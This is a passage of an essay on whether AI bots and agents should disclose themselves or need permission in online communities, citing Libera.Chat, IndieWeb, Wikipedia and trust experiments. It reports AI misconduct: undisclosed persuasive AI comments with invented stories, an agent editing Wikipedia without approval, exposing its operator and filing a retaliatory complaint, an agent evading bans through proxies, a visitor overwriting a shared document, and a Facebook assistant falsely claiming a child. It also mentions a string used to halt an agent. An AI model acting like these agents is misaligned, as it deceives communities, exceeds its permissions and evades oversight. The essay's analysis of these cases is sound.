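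Those reviewers were experts, but the newcomer with the broken spam filter can't judge an explanation of cache formats on its merits and has to rely on who is answering. Merit works well as a standard for a short piece of code with a test that anyone can run, but poorly for advice to a beginner.

Judging AI-assisted messages on quality alone would not necessarily favor them either. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, all four tools made comments longer and increased the number of "dislike" reactions. Participants in groups with the chat assistant or AI-written conversation starters found other people's comments less informative than participants in groups without AI did.

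### Labels that nobody reads

Most people close cookie notices on websites without reading them, and they would probably ignore an [LLM] prefix too if it appeared on every spellchecked line. They would then also overlook the prefix on an agent's messages, where it matters most.

Praliaskouski worried that the "Assisted By" lines at PostGIS would get noisy if a core contributor used AI a lot. Obe objected that naming the model felt like marketing for its maker, but she also thought it was the honest thing to do and would prompt reviewers to pay more attention. Santilli, who signs as strk, suggested that heavy users give their AI its own account, such as strk-ai, with a profile listing the models. The person who accepted its work into the project would still be responsible for it. In a chat channel, this would mean a separate nickname for the bot, which members would need to learn about only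 once.

This objection is mainly about the number of labels, so the natural reply is to use fewer. It is another reason to exempt AI help with spelling and translation, but a weak argument against flagging accounts run by software. If labels are rare, though, people may assume that a human wrote every unlabelled message.

Labels can also be useful even if nobody reads them day to day. In the PostGIS thread, Alexandre Lessard pointed out that if courts changed their view of AI code that draws on copyrighted work, "Assisted By" lines would make it easier to find the affected changes. Similarly, if a channel keeps logs, a moderator who discovers that a bot has been giving bad medical advice could search them for the bot's label.

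### Proving that one is human

If a channel requires models to identify themselves, an operator will eventually suspect somebody of breaking the rule. On IRC the operator may know only a nickname. A denial proves nothing, since a model can write one, so the operator would need a video call, a phone number or an identity document to settle the matter. A member who is hiding from a violent former partner might prefer to leave than provide any of these. Large platforms such as Reddit, which checks whether accounts are human, face the same problem.

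Innocent people will come under suspicion. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, participants in groups with no AI tool still believed that 13.8% of the others were using one, though a few may have opened a chatbot in another window. At that rate, about seven members of a channel of fifty could face questions.

The American legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo developed this objection in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), which examined laws that would make bots announce themselves. Enforcing such a law can threaten anonymity, even though the law itself doesn't censor any message or name the person behind the bot. If an anonymous person is accused of being an unlabelled bot, their obvious defence is to reveal who they are. Lamo and Calo also argued that the laws were poorly matched to the harms they were supposed to prevent, and that the systems for identifying bots could later help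 private companies or other governments censor people. They saw bots as a new medium of expression that can inform, entertain and criticise.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made related objections to California's bot bill in 2018. An early version would have required platforms to act on users' reports of unlabelled bots. The foundation feared that people would report accounts they disliked and platforms would mistakenly take down human speech. It also objected that a compulsory label could ruin satire, poetry and other art that people make with bots. Legislators removed the platforms' duties and passed a much narrower law.

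The constitutional part of this argument concerns governments. The volunteers who run a channel can require labels much as they can require everyone to write in English, and people who object can go elsewhere. But the practical part still applies, because a channel member who has to prove they aren't a bot loses anonymity just as a citizen would. Operators can avoid most of this harm by never demanding identity documents. They can put the duty on people who run bots, remove accounts for what they post, and let regular members vouch for newcomers. A careful agent would sometimes go undetected under these rules, but for a hobby channel that is probably better than asking fifty people for identification.

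### Games and experiments

Some communities don't want members to know which participants are models. Suppose a channel holds a weekly game in which several players are models and the others have to identify them. Labeling each message would give away the answer. Instead, the operators can write in the channel topic that some players are models and that they will reveal which ones at the end. People who read the topic before joining agree to play without labels, and they can still choose not to talk to models at all. People who join through a bridge from another platform may not see the topic, so they need to be told some other way.

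Research can often work the same way. People who sign up for a study like *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* can agree beforehand not to be told who is a model. Møller and colleagues built their own chat site and recruited people to use it, so they could test AI tools without putting anything into an existing community. This made the setting less realistic, since participants met in groups of five strangers and had ten minutes for each subject.

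Asking members beforehand would have spoiled the Zurich experiment, because a warning changes how people react. A looser form of consent could have affected the results less. The moderators of r/changemyview could have announced that researchers might post AI comments at some point during the next six months, and that anyone could opt out. Members would have become less suspicious as the weeks passed, though probably not as trusting as before, so the results would still have been somewhat distorted. If the moderators had refused, the researchers would have had to find another community or study another question.

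The usual alternative is debriefing, which means telling people afterwards what happened, answering their questions and letting them withdraw their data. Debriefing can correct a false belief, so someone who changed their mind because of an invented trauma counsellor can reconsider, but it can't give back the time they spent replying. It is also hard to do in a public forum, because it reaches only people who still use their accounts and happen to see the announcement, while others read the comments, believed them and left. Some posters in the Zurich experiment who deleted their posts may never have learned that they were arguing with a model.

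## The case for asking permission first, or admitting only people

The moderators of r/changemyview told the Zurich researchers that they would have refused permission for the experiment. Labelling every comment would not have satisfied them, because they did not want the comments in the forum at all. People who share this view think a bot should have a community's permission to take part, even if it is labelled.

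Disclosure rules and permission rules differ in who has to act. Suppose somebody connects a clearly labelled summarising bot to a channel for people who restore old radios. If the community requires only disclosure, the bot stays unless someone objects, and members who dislike it have to argue, go quiet or leave. A permission rule keeps the bot out until someone agrees, so its administrator has to make the case for it.

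Some communities would admit a language model if the people in charge agreed. Others want only people, and would refuse even a good bot whose administrator asked politely. Libera.Chat adopted a permission rule in May 2026. IndieWeb members moved towards admitting only people that August, after several visits from self-described AIs. Wikipedia requires approval for bots and forbids nearly all AI-generated text in its articles.

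### Libera.Chat's policy, rule by rule

In its 2024 guidelines, Libera Chat welcomed language models and asked mainly that people know about them. Its May 2026 policy, which moonmoon printed in full, instead treats every channel as opted out of language models until the channel's operators opt in. An administrator breaks this rule by connecting a bot first and announcing it afterward, because disclosure does not count as permission. Silence after the announcement would be weak evidence of consent, since many people in an IRC channel are connected but not reading.

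A named operator can opt a channel in by setting a topic that explicitly invites language models, which counts as both permission and disclosure. "LLM bots welcome" would qualify, but "An LLM bot is active here" would inform people without inviting any other model. Requiring a named operator stops a passer-by from opting in a whole channel by changing an unlocked topic. The policy is looser about bots in general, whose administrators may rely on permission in the topic even where ordinary members can edit it.

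A bot's administrator, not the bot, has to ask for permission, and may not use a language model to do it. The policy gives no reason, but an agent could send courteous requests to a thousand channels in an afternoon, and volunteers would have to read them. Writing a request takes a person some effort, and the operators then have someone to question. Under a related rule, a bot can't administer itself or another bot, so a person is always responsible.

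A language model bot's administrator, or another person who agrees to do it, must also have a client in every channel the bot joins. This is weaker than supervision, because an IRC client can stay connected while its owner sleeps. But it gives members a person in the channel to complain to.

The 2024 guidelines left open who should tell people about a model. The new policy assigns that duty, along with the others in this table:

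| Role | Before a model is used | While it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator of a language model bot | Get explicit permission from the channel's operators, without using a model to ask | Label the bot, make its administrator identifiable and reachable on the network, mark the text it generates, and keep a human companion in each channel |
| User of an AI feature in a chat program | Get permission from the channel's active operators, tell the channel, and use a tool that can include or exclude individual channels and users | Mark generated text, and preferably also messages to which a model contributed |
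| Channel operator | Decide whether to allow models | Make sure people learn about them as soon as possible, disclose in the topic or entry message that models may be present, and highlight known bots, for example with voice |

The policy requires a mark on text that a model generated, but only recommends one on messages to which a model contributed. In the support channel from the earlier example, Ana would have to mark the chatbot answer she posted without reading, but not the message whose spelling a model corrected. Her translated message might fall under either rule, since the model wrote all the words and Ana supplied all the content. The policy makes no exception for a model that runs on the user's own computer, because nobody else can verify that the model runs there.

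### Why agents stay out

Two rules in the policy together keep agents out, although no rule bans them by name. Bots may not join a channel without permission, and staff assume that a language model may at any moment do anything its software allows, whatever the administrator wrote in its prompt.

Two bots might run the same model in the same support channel. One passes each question to the model and posts its reply, so the model can write something foolish but can't join other channels. The other gives the model a command for joining channels and an instruction not to use it. Staff give that instruction no weight, and the policy lets them refuse to connect an agent that could easily be misconfigured, even if it has done no harm.

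In the network's FAQ, Libera Chat staff describe the policy as broadly "not compatible with" frameworks in which a model could act without a human starting the action. They say they can't be confident that a model able to change its own configuration will stay within the rules. At a meeting in July, Libera Chat reaffirmed that software that can theoretically "wander" should be banned, and cited agents that had caused trouble for their own administrators. It also decided not to list forbidden programs by name, because people whose software is missing from such a list tend to think they are exempt.

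This rule is hard on careful administrators, whose agents may never have misbehaved. It also limits channel operators, who can't have such an agent even if they want one, so on Libera.Chat a channel's permission is necessary but not always enough. The staff's position is still reasonable, because they can't read a stranger's prompt or check that a model will obey it, and an agent joining channels at random would bother people who hadn't agreed to it. An administrator who only wants a bot to answer questions in one channel can remove its command for joining others and lose little.

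### The self-described AIs at IndieWeb

The visitor that introduced itself in IndieWeb's chat on 18 August 2026 had apparently joined a video call on 5 August for the first Asia Pacific edition of Homebrew Website Club, where people discuss the websites they build. Eleven people joined the call. In *My first HWC*, flamedfury describes a participant that joined at the start with its camera and microphone off, wrote one note in the shared document, "I write. I am an AI.", and then overwrote the whole document. The hosts quickly removed it and blocked it from returning.

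Tantek, who mentioned more than one such visitor, added that the hosts had moved to a new document and a new video call. By the next day, members had started a wiki page collecting AI policies from personal websites, blogging challenges and their own meetups. When visitors turned up again for the 19 August meetup, the organisers started another new document and held the meeting without them.

The visitors varied in how much they disclosed. The note in the document on 5 August was blunt, but in the chat on 18 August only the footer of a website revealed that the visitor was an AI. Neither Tantek nor flamedfury describes a visitor naming the person who ran it.

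In the later Slack visit, the visitor politely admitted to being an AI, and members still banned the account. This suggests that disclosure wasn't what they cared about most. The case isn't a clean test, though, because members already connected the visitor with the overwritten document and might have banned a person with the same record.

Members objected to a program joining as a participant, not to software in general. Their channels use several older bots that announce meetings or keep archives, and nobody would mistake these for members. In *Note on "AI"*, Hidde gives a reason that many of them might share: "I'm on the indieweb to connect, as a human, to other humans." Hidde was explaining why a personal website contained no AI text, but the reason applies at least as well to a conversation. On 21 August members were still discussing a draft policy, and Tantek, who had called for a clear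 humans-only rule, was asking for views on how chatbots should take part, if at all.

### Wikipedia's rule and the agent that complained

For more than twenty years, Wikipedia has had a rule that a person must get approval for a bot and supervise it. In early March 2026 an account named TomWikiAssist began editing without approval. It created several articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as a language model's and flagged the account on 6 March. The account disclosed that it was an agent, built with Claude and a program called OpenClaw, only after this. Its user page included a promise that it would take responsibility for the accuracy of its work.

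Wikipedia already prohibited articles that a model had generated from scratch. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. Another blocked the account, despite the disclosure, for running an unapproved bot.

A few days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what it was for. The agent replied at length and, according to The Wikipedian, named its alleged operator without anyone asking, which may have broken Wikipedia's rule against exposing people's identities. An editor posted the string again, this time without effect, and later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The agent then filed a complaint on its talk page accusing the editor of incivility and harassment. After that, it could no longer post there either.

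In *The Interrogation*, a blog post of 12 March, the agent TomWikiAssist (2026) calls its block "Fair" but objects to the questions that followed, especially whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. It says that the operator set a general direction, that it chose the articles itself, and that the operator didn't review the edits before they went live. The post doesn't mention the complaint.

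The agent's operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), Jacobs thought Wikipedia lacked some important material and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an "overreaction" and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the posts are weak evidence that the agent resented its treatment of its own accord.

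Jacobs's case supports Libera.Chat's rule that a person must ask first. If Jacobs had applied for approval, he would have had to explain the plan to editors and answer their questions before the agent wrote anything. Instead, editors got a promise of responsibility from an account that they could block but had no other way to hold to that promise. The agent also named its operator without being prompted, which shows why Libera.Chat staff don't rely on what an administrator intended.

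404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that volunteers adopted a stricter guideline on 20 March. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, counted more than 40 editors in the discussion. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* gives the vote as 40–2 and notes that the agent was not the reason for the change. The guideline, *Writing articles with large language models*, prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use one to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as it adds nothing of its own and they review the result. Separate guidance allows them to use one to translate articles from other Wikipedias. The German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February, with almost two-thirds of voters in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated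 articles, AI may only assist*.

This rule forbids a paragraph written by a model even if it is labelled. Editors have two reasons for this. The guideline is based on quality, since generated text often breaks Wikipedia's core rules on content. Barkeep49, an influential editor, also told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that humans write the content. If models stopped making things up, only the argument from quality would weaken. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that newer models invent less but that the problem remains "very, very bad".

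Libera.Chat staff are closer to Barkeep49 when they write that their policy keeps the network a place for people to interact with other people. Brockman is too. His staff disliked getting requests from a coworker's ChatGPT, and he concluded, in a remark Willison quoted, that people want AI to give them back time or improve their time together, not to become a layer between them. Neither better models nor better labels would resolve this objection.

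### What communities give up

Suppose a newcomer to a support channel for mail software asks at three in the morning why the spam filter has stopped, and leaves after twenty minutes without a reply. A regular answers at breakfast, but the newcomer never sees it because the channel keeps no history for them. A bot with access to the manual might have helped. Under a permission rule, the operators can invite one. If they admit only people, the newcomer has to look elsewhere. However, when Facebook's assistant replied to questions that nobody had answered, it falsely claimed to have a child. How much a community loses by keeping a bot out therefore depends on how good the bot would have been.

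Wales would not let an AI edit articles directly, but he thought agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. People would still do the writing and make the decisions, and a community that requires permission could accept this use while refusing all others.

Asking permission only works if somebody is there to give it. According to Libera.Chat, an informal channel on its network expires only after nobody on the channel's access list has joined for 60 days. Until then, the regulars could not admit a bot even if they all wanted it. This is a minor drawback, since they can start another channel.

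Admitting only people makes joining slower and less private, because someone has to check each newcomer. Handmade Cities, a community of programmers that organises meetups, describes its members as "known humans". To join its chat, according to Handmade Cities' *Chat Server* (2026), a person submits an email address, a real name and, if they like, a personal website. The founder or a volunteer usually reviews the application within three business days. People who have met another member in person can receive a "Verified Human" badge. Once approved, members may use any username, so they can keep their real name from other members but not from the reviewers. This suits a group whose members want to know each other for a long time, but a wait of up to three business days would make a support channel nearly useless.

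Screening applications also takes work, and a language model can fill one in. Kyle Kingsbury suspected a spam campaign of using a model to write plausible applications to join a server on the social network Mastodon. Willison (2025) quoted Kingsbury as lacking the time and emotional energy to screen out such attacks, knowing that a wrong decision would deprive a real person of their connection to a niche community. Requiring permission for bots is less work for moderators, who can let people in freely and deal with bots as they notice them.

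A community that shuts out AI readers also loses some of its audience. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, argues that agents now read forums on behalf of people who may never visit or join. Someone with a broken spam filter might get advice from a forum's regulars this way without knowing the forum exists. One forum owner replied by asking why they should let AI crawlers flood their server. The question is fair, because the owner pays for the server while most of the benefit goes to strangers and the companies that run the agents.

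### Whether operators can speak for members

Under Libera.Chat's policy, one operator can opt in a whole channel by setting the topic. Members get a notice but do not vote on the decision. Operators do not necessarily represent anyone, since a person can become an operator by being the first to enter an empty channel.

The network already expects anyone who wants to publish the log of a single conversation to get permission from everybody who took part, but it lets a channel's owners authorise logging for the whole channel. Members who dislike the owners' rules can leave. That works well for a channel about mail software, but less well for a small support group for people with an illness, whose members may have nowhere else to go and have already told one another private things.

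The policy gives individuals a little protection by requiring that AI features in other people's chat programs be able to leave out particular users. A member could ask another member who uses AI to translate the channel to exclude their messages. The policy doesn't require this of bots that the operators have admitted.

Some communities let members discuss AI use directly. *Zeitgeist and other Fediverse LLMs* (Phiffer, 2026) opened a discussion on social.coop, a Fediverse server, about an app that uses a language model to summarise the last 24 hours of a person's feed. Many people who replied to the app's announcement had objected that it processed their posts without consent. Wikipedia's guideline also came out of an open discussion, although only about 40 editors took part, a tiny fraction of those who edit the site.

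A vote of all members is unrealistic in a channel where half of them are inactive, but an operator could easily announce the plan and wait a week for responses. Wrongly admitting a bot can do more harm than wrongly refusing one, because the bot may send members' words to a company before anybody objects, whereas members without a bot can still use a chatbot in another window. That is a good reason to keep channels opted out by default, even if operators represent members imperfectly.

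### Whether a ban drives AI into hiding

A community that admits only people will exclude agents that announce themselves but may miss those that don't. The Wikipedian calls TomWikiAssist "the polite version" because it announced itself, and considers agents that never do so the real challenge. Even TomWikiAssist identified itself only after volunteers had flagged its writing.

On 19 March editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had edited a range of articles, ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Nothing in The Wikipedian's account shows that whoever ran HermeneuticMind knew about the TomWikiAssist case, so it is not clear that the ban on TomWikiAssist led to this secrecy. Some people would also hide their use of AI whatever the rules were. The Zurich researchers hid theirs because disclosure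 would have spoiled their results, and spammers hide theirs because nobody wants spam.

A ban on AI is more likely to change the behaviour of people who would otherwise be honest, and they have more reason to disclose an AI if doing so could get it approved. An administrator with a useful answering bot has a reason to approach the operators of a Libera.Chat channel, because they may allow it. Someone who runs an agent in a community that bans AI has no chance of approval, and so has more to gain by keeping quiet.

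Communities can give fewer people a reason to hide their use of AI. Wikipedia did this by letting editors polish their own prose with a model, so someone writing in a second language has nothing to conceal. Under its guideline, style alone does not justify sanctions, because some people naturally write like language models. Moderators could similarly remove a disclosed agent and tell its administrator what they would accept instead, such as a bot that answers questions in one channel while the administrator is present.

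## What AI labels do to trust

Someone who could hide their use of AI will probably consider what they might lose by admitting it. Supporters of disclosure tend to expect it to build trust, while opponents expect it to reduce trust. Both sides can cite experiments, partly because people can trust a message, its poster, the AI behind it and the community to different degrees.

A single AI label can lower trust in one thing and raise it in another. Suppose Ana pastes a chatbot's answer into the mail software channel and marks it [LLM]. The newcomer may doubt the advice. The regulars may like Ana's openness, or think less of her for not writing the answer herself. Their opinion of the chatbot will probably depend on whether the fix works. They may also be more confident that people wrote the unmarked messages.

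### People who admit to using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published 13 experiments in 2025 on people who disclose using AI in their work, and disclosure lowered trust in every one. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

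Participants in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, who included legal analysts and hiring managers, trusted people less for disclosing that they had used AI. Schilke and Reimann put the number of participants at more than 5,000 in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), but Dibia's *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) gives more than 3,000. The loss of trust was slightly smaller among participants who liked technology. Gentler wordings, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output, also reduced trust. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, according to LeeYouk's review of the research in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026).

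Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to a loss of legitimacy, meaning the sense that somebody is acting properly for the setting. For a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they analysed written interviews to see what bothers people about AI use, then ran an experiment in which participants judged a described situation. Disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed to the job. The work then seemed less authentic, meaning less reflective of the person's own judgement, and trust fell. A second experiment found the same pattern. In one of their examples, a human resources manager says that ChatGPT helped to shortlist job candidates. Colleagues might worry that the manager avoided making the judgement personally, even if the shortlist was good.

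If this explanation is right, part of the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal, because it will no longer seem atypical. The other parts may last longer, since people can still look lazy when they give AI a task that others expected them to do themselves. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

Lower trust can be justified. For example, students may be right to trust a professor less for using software to mark their essays if the software marks badly. The experiments measure how much people trust someone, but they can't show how much trust that person deserves.

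### Admitting it or getting caught

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell more when someone else exposed a person's AI use, for instance with an AI detector, than when the person disclosed it. They conclude that being upfront may be the better policy.

*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) reports a similar result among 1,500 people who read public health messages. Readers who learned at the start that AI had produced a message found it less credible and retained 17% less of its information, but they thought no worse of the institution behind it. Readers who learned only afterwards found the institution much less trustworthy and less transparent. Those who were told nothing about AI didn't suspect it. For an organisation that expects to keep talking to the same public, early disclosure is probably worth the loss of credibility in the message.

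But this doesn't mean disclosing is always better for a person's reputation, because many people who hide their use of AI are never exposed. Let *d* be the trust a person loses by disclosing, *e* the larger amount they lose if exposed, and *p* the chance of exposure. A person who hides their use loses *p* × *e* on average, which is less than *d* whenever *p* is below *d*/*e*. For example, if they would lose 18 points of trust by disclosing and 30 by being exposed (both numbers are invented), they lose less on average by hiding as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%.

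The chance grows with the number of messages. If each hidden AI message carries an independent 1% risk of exposure, a visitor who posts one and leaves has almost nothing to fear, while a regular who posts 100 has about a 63% chance of getting caught at least once. Self-interest therefore pushes regulars towards honesty much more than it pushes passers-by. (It ignores the harm to people who relied on the hidden messages, which is the main reason to disclose.)

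The results also bear on whether to use AI at all. People who write their own messages can be honest about it without losing trust. When Ana already knows the fix, she can type "I deleted the cache folder and it was fine again" in a few seconds. An AI version that she has to label would lower trust in her for very little gain. A member who needs a model to write in English doesn't have that choice. Since even "AI only proofread this" lowered trust, requiring a label on corrected grammar would make that member look less committed for no good reason. This further supports exempting help with language.

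### Why a bot in a channel may be different

In the Arizona experiments, participants judged a person or firm that had used AI for some of their work. The closest parallel in a chat channel is a member who pastes a chatbot's answer under their own nickname. A coworker who has ChatGPT ask for help is a similar case, and OpenAI's staff reacted to that much as you would expect from the experiments.

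Nobody expects a labelled answering bot to put in effort, so people have no reason to feel that it has avoided work. They may judge its administrator, but few would think less of someone for not personally answering questions at three in the morning. People are more likely to ask whether the administrator keeps the bot from posting nonsense.

The relationships in online communities also differ from those in the experiments. A volunteer in a hobby channel owes the others less than a professor owes fee-paying students, which might make the penalty smaller. But members of a community like IndieWeb come specifically to talk to people, so they might object more strongly than an investor reading an advertisement. A regular with ten years of good answers can probably admit to using a model once without much damage, while a newcomer has only a first message to be judged by. The experiments don't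 show how these differences combine, so the 16–20% figures are a poor guide to what would happen in a particular channel.

### Whether people believe a labelled message less

A label could lower trust in the person without making the message less convincing. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested whether labels affect persuasion with 1,601 Americans (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Each read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told a third group nothing about the author.

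The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. At the bottom of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. However, the message moved older readers about 3 points less when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a human expert had.

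The test was good in that 94.6% of people who saw the AI label believed it. However, "expert AI model" is more flattering than [LLM], and people had little reason to hold strong views on the four policies. The messages also relied on evidence and expert opinion. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound personal, which matters for a forum like r/changemyview, where undisclosed AI accounts invented life stories.

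Other experiments have found that labels make text seem less accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a random sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article with an AI label. The label lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. Earlier experiments had disagreed, perhaps because many relied on people who volunteer for online studies, as Gallegos and colleagues did. People may also rate a labelled text as a little less reliable and still let it change their minds.

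The wording may matter as well. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* describes a study in which 40 people read news stories with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed version, but readers checked sources more often with either disclosure. Ideally, a short prefix such as [LLM] would also increase checking without reducing trust, though a study of 40 people could easily miss a modest loss of trust. Readers may also misunderstand short labels. LeeYouk's review mentions research that traced distrust of AI-labelled headlines to readers' assumption that AI had done everything.

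*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) notes that people generally value AI labels and would like to see one on all AI content on social media, but it also cites studies in which people engaged less with labelled posts. Someone who posts for attention therefore has a reason to leave the label off even if the audience wants it.

Without a label, AI editing may have no effect on trust. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people LinkedIn posts, some of which a model had rewritten. The rewriting had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the posts. When later asked to pick out the rewritten posts, people were right 49% of the time. One version of the instructions also told the model to insert an idea that was not in the original post, and readers rated those posts as more trustworthy. Ana's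 reworded message, which turned one lucky fix into a known problem, might also have seemed more trustworthy to the newcomer. When nobody discloses AI use, people may keep trusting posts that don't deserve it.

### Labelled AI in a conversation

A notice in a chat has to compete with the impression that the conversation makes. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that had been instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation reading "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw none. The banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, including trust in the chatbot, people's belief that they had been in the right, and their willingness to make amends.

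Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. These banners lowered trust a little, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the measure. But people who saw them were about as likely as everyone else to come away thinking they had been right.

The basic banner probably told people nothing new, since they were talking one-to-one with something that behaved like a chatbot. In a channel, where a nickname could belong to a person or a bot, the same words would often tell people something they didn't know. The experiment is better evidence against relying on a notice to protect people from a bot's influence than against telling them that it is a bot.

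Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, came much closer to a channel. They put people into chat groups of four or five for ten minutes to discuss whether health care should use AI. In some groups, a bot called Alex compared the conversation with a list of arguments after two, five and eight minutes, and posted one that nobody had raised. A first experiment with 1,786 people tested the bot without an AI label. In a second, with 2,611 people, the researchers also varied what appeared beside its name, much as a chat program might mark a bot's nickname:

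| How the bot appeared | Different arguments per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 |

Labelling the moderator as an AI made no significant difference to the number of arguments each person raised. Compared with people in groups that had no bot, people raised 2.0 more arguments with the unlabelled moderator and 1.2 more with the labelled one. The label may have weakened the moderator's effect somewhat, but the gap could be chance. A bot meant only to get people to consider more arguments seems able to be labelled as an AI and still be useful.

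Members of groups with the moderator bot felt that their discussions represented all views less well than members of groups without it did, and the AI label made little difference. This suggests that some people dislike a bot's interruptions whatever name it uses. The three main outcomes did not include trust, though, and each group met only once. People might react differently to a labelled bot that had been in their channel for a year.

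Researchers have also put hidden AI into group discussions. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) had people work on a task for ten minutes with teammates who might be AI agents, then rate how trustworthy each was and guess which were human. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports a November 2026 study that compared all-human discussions with discussions that included AI agents, and asked participants afterwards whether they thought any agents were present. Neither study compared labelled agents with unlabelled ones, so they can't show what effect a label would have had.

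### Cooperation with a known machine

Older research on games suggested that telling people they are dealing with a bot reduces cooperation. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2019, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. People played with a bot or a human and were told either the truth or a falsehood about which it was. Bots got more cooperation from people than humans did, but they lost this advantage when people knew they were playing with a bot. People's bias against the bots persisted even though the bots kept cooperating.

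Later studies have often found the same reluctance, and a 2025 paper named it the "machine penalty". But the penalty doesn't appear everywhere. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, ran a group game with 236 people. Three people and a bot each received 100 tokens per round for ten rounds and chose how many to put in a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally among the four. A player got back only 0.375 tokens for each one they put in, but if everyone gave everything, all four would end the round with 150.

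The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Any effect on contributions was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. Excluding the 44 people who doubted what they were told about their group didn't change the result.

However, players saw only the total in the pot, so they couldn't tell who had given what, which made it hard to hold a label against any one player. They barely reacted even to whether the bot gave all its tokens or none of them. But in a chat channel, every message appears next to a nickname, and people can decide to help one nickname and ignore another. The prisoner's dilemma is a better model of that, and it suggests that a labelled agent asking for help would get less of it. People who would rather help humans would see this as a benefit of the label.

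### What labels do to the messages without them

When some messages carry an AI label, people may assume that humans wrote the others. Researchers call this implied authenticity. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan measured it in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026) with 877 German Instagram users. Each user saw twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered, and judged whether the event in each post had happened. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, with the text "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

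Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by nearly 0.3 standard deviations. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about 2 points on a 100-point scale. This rise is only a fifth the size of the drop for labelled images, but it applies to everything without a label. It was clearest for real photographs, where it made people more accurate. It was smaller and not statistically significant for unlabelled AI images, where it would mislead people, but the sample was too small to establish that the two rises differed.

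*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same effect in two experiments with 11,044 people. Labelling only some AI images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. Labels also lowered belief in posts whose claims were true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that once AI images carried labels, people became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Some people apparently took the lack of a label as a sign that the claim was true, when it meant only that the picture was not AI-made.

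All these experiments used images on social media, so the size of the effect in a text channel is uncertain. A newcomer there who sees one nickname marked as a bot will still tend to assume that the rest are people, and will usually be right if members follow the rule. The more AI messages go unlabelled, the more often this assumption will be wrong. Operators can reduce the risk by wording the notice carefully. "Known bots have a + beside their names" is a weaker claim than "Bots have a + beside their names" because it allows for bots that aren't marked.

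Labels can also reduce trust more when people and AI are mixed. In 2019, researchers led by Maurice Jakesch showed people human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts and attributed some of them to AI. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the attribution lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Most channels that use labels mix people and AI. A labelled bot would probably lose less trust in a channel set up for bots than as the only AI among forty people.

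### Suspicion when nothing carries a label

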